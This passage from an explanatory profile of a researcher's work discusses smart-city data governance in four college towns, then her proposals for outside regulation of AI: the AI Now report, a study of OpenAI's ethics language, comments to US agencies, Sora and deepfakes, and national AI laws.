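The groups differed only moderately, since even the third was just slightly dissatisfied on average. Some of the contentment also rested on doubtful beliefs. One person in the first group assumed that devices could exchange data only if their owner had deliberately linked them, and considered linking them to be consent. This person might have joined the third group after learning that devices can find one another without the owner's help.

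All of these figures describe what people said they would do, and nobody observed whether they did it. Saying you would use a work-around is much easier than setting one up. Even people who try may fail, as users of the two apps that ignored their location settings did. Only 28% of respondents said they learned about their devices' privacy from privacy policies, slightly fewer than relied on online forums, which means many would not know what they needed to work around.

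### Smart cities

People can replace a smart television with an ordinary one, but they have to use whatever traffic lights their city installs. Sanfilippo, Madison and Frischmann, in the *Introduction* to *Governing Smart Cities as Knowledge Commons* (2023), advise readers to insert "supposedly" whenever they see "smart", then ask who is getting smarter and who is gaining power. They wanted the book's case studies to advance research and help cities considering such technology.

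A city can count its free parking spaces with cameras or, as Disney does, with weight sensors in each space. The cameras collect far more information, but Sanfilippo and Frischmann point out in *A Proposal for Principled Decision-Making*, a chapter of the book, that the two systems look equivalent to an official who only wants to manage scarce parking. The cameras' operator could use the extra information to charge drivers of expensive cars more, or share it with others. The city's purchasing rules may cover the price of the cameras without making anyone responsible for these later uses.

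Disney uses weight sensors, but it still monitors visitors almost everywhere at Walt Disney World, which Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider studied in another chapter. They found that many of its practices would be inappropriate in other settings but met expectations there, because visitors trusted Disney and it had a history of responding to them. Disney's success would not justify using the same sensors in an ordinary city, because residents are not on holiday and may not trust the city.

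In the book's *Conclusion*, Frischmann, Madison and Sanfilippo found that cities often published data without explaining their decisions. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs planned a high-tech waterfront district that was never built. The public could read hundreds of lengthy documents about the plans, but the financial arrangements and the specific technologies remained hidden. The editors call for "deep" transparency, which includes a city's reasons and its plans for the data, and consider Seattle the closest to achieving it. They also found that technology did not make agencies cooperate. In Philadelphia, the several agencies that dealt with vacant land had long shared little data, and new software could not by itself overcome their divisions.

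The editors first called their observations "lessons learned", then decided that this was too strong for a small number of very different cases. Ostrom had derived design principles from long-lasting fisheries and irrigation systems, but the editors thought it was too early to do the same for urban data. Sanfilippo and Frischmann instead proposed that cities work through a list of questions.

### Four college towns

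Sanfilippo and Frischmann (2023) tried out an expanded list of 29 questions in *Slow-governance in smart cities*, a study of intersections around university campuses where sensors, cameras and adaptive signals were meant to protect pedestrians. They define "slow governance" as deciding what a system is for, and who will control it, before buying or installing it. The questions include whether the community has a genuine problem, what the alternatives are, who will have access to the data, and whether officials are likely to extend the system to new uses. Sanfilippo and Frischmann don't prescribe answers, so one town may let the police use traffic footage and another may refuse, as long as each makes a decision.

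For the comparison, they analysed 253 documents and 62 news articles published over 15 years.

| | Madison, Wisconsin | Princeton, New Jersey | College Station, Texas | College Park, Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Planning from 2007, system from 2021 | From 2019 | From 2016 | From 2019 |
| Public participation | Comments, meetings, surveys, committee seats | Comments, meetings | None identified | None identified |
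| Public reaction | High satisfaction | Early concerns, later resolved | Confusion and frustration | Frustration |

In Madison, the city and the University of Wisconsin spent more than a decade using surveys, town hall meetings and referendums to learn what people wanted. Student government had seats on a committee. By the time they installed the system, they had settled the main disagreements and learned to combine it with rerouting cars while students walked between classes.

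Princeton moved faster, after drivers had hit several pedestrians and cyclists. It introduced new crossings, variable signals and cameras at the same time, which confused people at one busy intersection. Residents also objected when the authorities shared footage with the police for automatic ticketing. After several rounds of feedback, Princeton scaled back the ticketing and set clearer limits on the data. The town and university eventually declared the project a success, with fewer accidents.

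In College Station, home of Texas A&M University, the signals often held up traffic when no pedestrians were there. Engineers had simulated the effects beforehand, but their model was too simple, and the university's transport institute later switched off some features. College Park kept its system, although many drivers took detours to avoid it. Both projects had grown out of research, and Sanfilippo and Frischmann thought the public documents gave the impression that researchers were experimenting on the public. They could not answer many of their questions from those documents, so either nobody had considered them or nobody had published the answers.

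The contrast supports their argument, but four towns that differ in much besides governance cannot establish it. People in Madison were used to walking, while College Station has a strong driving culture and College Park lies among the commuter roads of Washington, DC. Madison's system was also only about two years old when the study appeared. The verdicts also depend heavily on public satisfaction. Pedestrians might consider College Park's system a success, since its stated aim was to put safety ahead of avoiding delays and pedestrian safety improved more than expected, though perhaps only because drivers stayed away.

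Slow governance can also do harm, since people can be hurt at a dangerous crossing while a committee deliberates. Sanfilippo and Frischmann reply that a city that has worked out its rules once can introduce later systems more quickly, a point Sanfilippo repeated in Route Fifty's *What early adopters get wrong* (2023). Princeton suggests another answer, because it listened to complaints and was willing to undo part of what it had built, even though it did not govern slowly. Its experience fits Sanfilippo and Frischmann's qualified phrase, "slow (or at least, appropriately paced) governance", better than the term in their title.

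## How does she think AI should be governed?

Sanfilippo and her co-authors want people outside AI companies to make binding rules for those companies, and want the rules to suit the setting where people use each system. They have set out parts of this position in an institutional report, a study of OpenAI's public writing, comments to US agencies and a comparison of national laws.

### The AI Now report

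The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo, Whittaker and Crawford, 2017) reviewed recent research in four areas: labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. It presents its ten recommendations as the views of the AI Now Institute, so they cannot be credited to Sanfilippo alone, but several of them reappear in her later work.

The boldest recommendation was that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, should stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. Judges were already using proprietary software to help decide on bail and sentences. A defendant who cannot find out how the software reached its estimate has little chance of contesting it. But the authors add that such systems should "at a minimum" be open to public auditing, testing and review, so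 an agency could apparently keep its software if it let people inspect it.

Four recommendations were that companies should test their systems for bias and errors before release, that they should monitor them afterwards, and that the field should set standards for auditing systems in everyday use and for recording where training data came from. Two more were for research on the use of AI to hire and manage workers and on the social history behind biased data. Another two were that companies and universities should publish figures on the participation of women and minorities in building AI, and that the industry should hire experts from outside computer science and give them power over decisions.

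The last recommendation was to back ethical codes with strong oversight and accountability. Campolo and colleagues doubted that voluntary codes could cope with companies that developed AI quickly and often in secret.

### How OpenAI writes about ethics

Sanfilippo returned to this problem with two doctoral students in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), which examines how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote about ethics, safety and related ideas from December 2015 to July 2025. The researchers collected 424 articles from the company's website and reviewed 180 publications it had written or co-written. They sorted words into 75 concepts and counted how often each concept appeared per year. They also used software to group phrases with similar meanings, and read the texts that contained any form of "ethic".

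Such words appeared in only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) and 31 of the publications (17.2%). The table gives the researchers' yearly counts for some of the concepts in the web articles.

| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Governance | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
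| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Even those 16 articles were rarely about ethics. Eleven used the word once. The article that used it most announced the appointment of a chief compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber had included the word "ethics". OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the main text. Two of the three publications that used the word most were collaborations with outside authors, and the researchers suggested that such partners encourage the company to discuss ethics explicitly.

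Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into the language of safety and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). They think this helped win over technical teams, investors and partners but pushed aside questions about justice and society. In their view, talk of safety favours staff who work on technical risk and compliance, while talk of alignment sidelines social scientists, civil society and the communities that AI affects. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, they also criticise OpenAI's executives for stressing catastrophic risks while deflecting attention from nearer problems such as job losses. They do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

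They say they found significant ethics-washing, which means using the language of ethics for reputation without accepting binding constraints. They also cite OpenAI's reinstatement of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, days after its board dismissed him, as evidence that governance inside a company can give way under pressure. They conclude that accountability must be "exogenously imposed", from outside the company. They also want lasting discussion among the groups with a stake in AI, because occasional events and partnerships are not enough.

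The counts show convincingly that OpenAI seldom uses the word "ethics" on its website. But the yearly figures for "ethics" add up to 16, the number of articles that used the word, although five of those articles used it more than once. The figure of seven for 2024 may therefore count articles, while the 687 for "safety" counts mentions. If so, the researchers' description implies that the 2024 articles used "ethics" at most 17 times, so the gap remains very large. The counts also aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year, so some of the growth in "safety" may just reflect more text.

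Judging what a text is about from the words it uses is harder. The researchers noticed that "policy" appeared 143 times in the 2017 web articles, mostly because engineers use the word for the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. A text can also deal with ethics without using the word. One of the 16 articles, about protecting children, used the phrase "ethical innovation", but it would have dealt with an ethical matter without that phrase. Wilfley and colleagues also looked for related words such as "bias" and "harm", and judged that OpenAI treated these as technical or reputational matters. That judgement supports their argument better than the counts do, though it depends more on interpretation.

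The charge of ethics-washing needs a different kind of evidence. OpenAI hardly mentions ethics, so it is a strange example of a company that uses ethical language to improve its reputation. The researchers could answer that "safety" and "responsible" now serve the same purpose, since the scholars they cite include such words. But they would then have to show that OpenAI's safety promises did not constrain what it built or released, and they leave the comparison with practice to future research. Sanfilippo had compared written policies with what the software did in her study of disaster apps, but here she and her co-authors have only the written material.

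They also studied only one company. Without figures for other AI developers, nobody can tell whether 3.8% is unusually low, and they call for that comparison too. Their case for outside accountability therefore depends mainly on the Altman episode and on the more general argument that a company should not control the people who check its conduct.

### Advice to US agencies

Sanfilippo had already asked the US government for outside checks on AI. In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on information policy, invited comments on AI accountability. She replied with three colleagues, including Zachary Kilhoffer, according to her lab's list of *Publications*. They asked for monitoring, enforcement and remedies for harm, particularly anti-discrimination rules and audits suited to the context. For instance, a hiring tool that rejects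 older applicants and a diagnostic tool that misses heart disease in women fail in different ways and fall under different laws. An auditor who used the same checklist for both could easily overlook either failure.

Sanfilippo's group submitted one of more than 1,400 comments, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). NTIA's report recommended that federal agencies design audits with companies and advocacy groups, and develop standards for who is liable when AI causes harm. This was close to what the group wanted, but with so many comments there is no way to tell whether theirs made a difference.

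The following year, she and four colleagues submitted *Commentary on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Sanfilippo, Rajesh and colleagues) in response to draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. The guidance covered the risk that people would deliberately use the most advanced AI models to cause harm. "Dual-use" technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, observed in its own response (*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*) that the draft was mainly about closed models from large technology companies. Sanfilippo has also co-written comments on copyright and AI, and on ethical guidelines for research that uses "pervasive data", such as data about people from online services.

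### Generated video, deepfakes and misinformation

She and her co-authors made more detailed proposals about Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video system. *‘Sora is incredible and scary’* (Zhou, Choudhry and colleagues, 2025) is based on 292 comments from four popular posts on X in early 2024, before the public could use Sora. Commenters worried about fabricated court evidence, pornography depicting real people, election propaganda and the loss of creative jobs. Many distrusted OpenAI because it was secretive and seemed to care mainly about profit. Some wanted a law requiring labels on AI-generated video. Others objected that people would crop the labels out or that legislators were too slow, and some preferred teaching the public to check sources.

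Zhou and colleagues recommended watermarking, which marks a video as AI-generated. They wanted the companies that produce AI systems to be responsible for it, because users vary in technical skill and the smaller number of producers would be easier to police. This is a good reason to start with the companies, but it doesn't resolve the objection that a watermark can be cropped out. Watermarking also does nothing about video from a developer who ignores the law.

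They also proposed applying existing laws, including those on discrimination, obscenity and child protection, to new harms. Lawyers had already done this for victims of revenge pornography and deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos of real people. For example, someone who took an intimate photograph of herself generally owns the copyright and can demand that a website remove it. But the victim of a deepfake did not make the image and may have no such claim, so some harms will probably need new laws.

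Third, Zhou and colleagues recommended applying accessibility standards, which help disabled people use a system and often make it easier for everyone to use. They thought this would also address complaints that safety restrictions would make Sora unusable. This seems their weakest proposal, because a system can be easy to operate and still refuse too many requests. Finally, they wanted regulators to be "entrepreneurial", testing flexible rules and revising them based on the results.

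The comments show a range of worries but not how common they are. The researchers kept 139 of the nearly 10,000 comments on OpenAI's own post after leaving out those they found uninformative. They acknowledge that their choice of posts may have shaped the recommendations, and that early comments may have influenced later ones.

Sanfilippo has also written about misinformation more broadly. Her lab's list includes a 2024 review with Xiaohua Awa Zhu and Shengnan Yang of how people govern it, and a 2025 book with Melissa Ocepek, *Governing Misinformation in Everyday Knowledge Commons*.

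Automated guesses can also produce false information about a person. In an op-ed, *Generative AI and its rapid incorporation into advertising*, Sanfilippo recalls frequent advertisements inviting her to join studies of Sanfilippo syndrome, a rare genetic condition that she does not have but that shares her surname. A rule protecting medical records would not have prevented this, since the advertisers needed only her name.

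### Comparing national laws

In *Critically Comparing Global AI Regulations* (Silva, Kilhoffer and colleagues, 2025), Sanfilippo and her coauthors compared documents on AI regulation from 64 countries, the European Union and the African Union. In North and South America they found regulatory capture, where industry bends regulation to its own interests. In Africa they found "decolonial dissent" from an emerging global consensus. They also found similarities across countries in both language and substance.

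Eryclis Silva, the lead author, had published figures from an earlier stage of the research in *Decoding Global AI Governance* (2024). It applied the institutional grammar from Sanfilippo's privacy research to 1,065 documents in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In national AI strategies, 71% of the statements were strategies in the grammatical sense, 26% were norms, and only 3% were rules with a sanction. Even in laws and bills, which are meant to bind people, only 14% of the statements were rules with a sanction, while 39% were strategies and 47% were norms.

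Silva also scored how tentative the language was, giving laws and bills 0.56 and national strategies 0.31. Silva took this to mean that the laws were less clear about enforcement. The strategies may instead sound more confident because they impose few duties that need enforcing.

The similarity scores between documents are also hard to interpret. The African Union's documents scored 87% for similarity to the EU's, and the United States' scored 81%. Silva attributes such scores to European influence, but texts on the same subject share much of their vocabulary, and China's documents were as similar to Japan's as to the EU's, at 85%. Many countries adopted provisions from the EU's AI Act before it had passed, which is better evidence of influence. The African Union's high score also seems to conflict with the finding of dissent, although a few dissenting passages might barely change a long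 document's score.

### One authority or several?

Silva describes law as only one of four ways of governing AI, alongside technical design, social norms and markets. That fits Sanfilippo's broader preference for polycentric governance, or shared authority. Similarly, under her group's proposals, federal agencies would write rules for particular settings, courts would apply existing law to new harms, and companies would have to label what their systems produce.

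The main argument for this arrangement is that people close to a problem know things that a central planner does not. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases this argument on the work of the political scientist James Scott, who studied how states' grand schemes failed when they suppressed local practical knowledge. Nurses, for example, may know that their colleagues ignore a hospital's automated warnings at busy times. A national regulator could approve the warning system without learning this.

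There are also good reasons to centralise. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) considers the choice at the international level. A single body could be more efficient and have more political power, but it could also be slow and brittle. With several authorities, a company may be able to choose the most lenient. Regulatory capture is a danger either way, since a company that captures a single regulator has captured the whole system, while small regulators may be easier to influence one at a time.

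General-purpose AI makes it harder to divide up the work of governance. In 2017, the AI Now 2017 Report could discuss a bail system as a matter for the courts. A company now trains one model that courts, hospitals and schools may all use. Each can restrict how its own staff use the model, but none controls how the company trains it or tests it before release. Sanfilippo's proposals probably need a strong central regulator for developers, which a polycentric system can include alongside local regulators for particular uses.

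### Can imposed rules be legitimate?

Her call for imposed rules can be consistent with her work on privacy, in which she and her co-authors expected people to dispute the legitimacy of rules that gave them no say and no way to leave. A rule can be imposed on a company and still be made with the people its systems affect. The US National Institutes of Health did something similar when it required medical researchers to give patients a role in governance. Wilfley and colleagues ask for both outside accountability and ongoing discussion with the groups concerned.

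The two demands are therefore compatible, but meeting one does not guarantee the other. If industry has captured a legislature, as Silva and colleagues found in the Americas, the resulting law comes from outside the company but may still serve its interests. Regulators cannot exclude companies, because they need information from them about how the systems work, but they must not let the companies decide how to act on it.

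It is also unclear who should represent the people affected. Patients with a rare disease can choose someone to speak for them in a research network, but a widely used chatbot affects people with little in common, including some who never use it. Representation is easier when rules cover a particular setting. Students can help decide how their university uses AI, for example, but the university's rules cannot determine how a developer trains the model.

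The rules in force in December 2026 meet Sanfilippo's demands to different degrees. In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Because the commitments are voluntary and the companies hire the auditors themselves, the arrangement falls short of the accountability that Wilfley and colleagues want.

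The European Union comes closer. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). In the institutional grammar, these are rules. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Those investigations would begin to show how the Commission uses its powers and how much it listens to people outside the industry.
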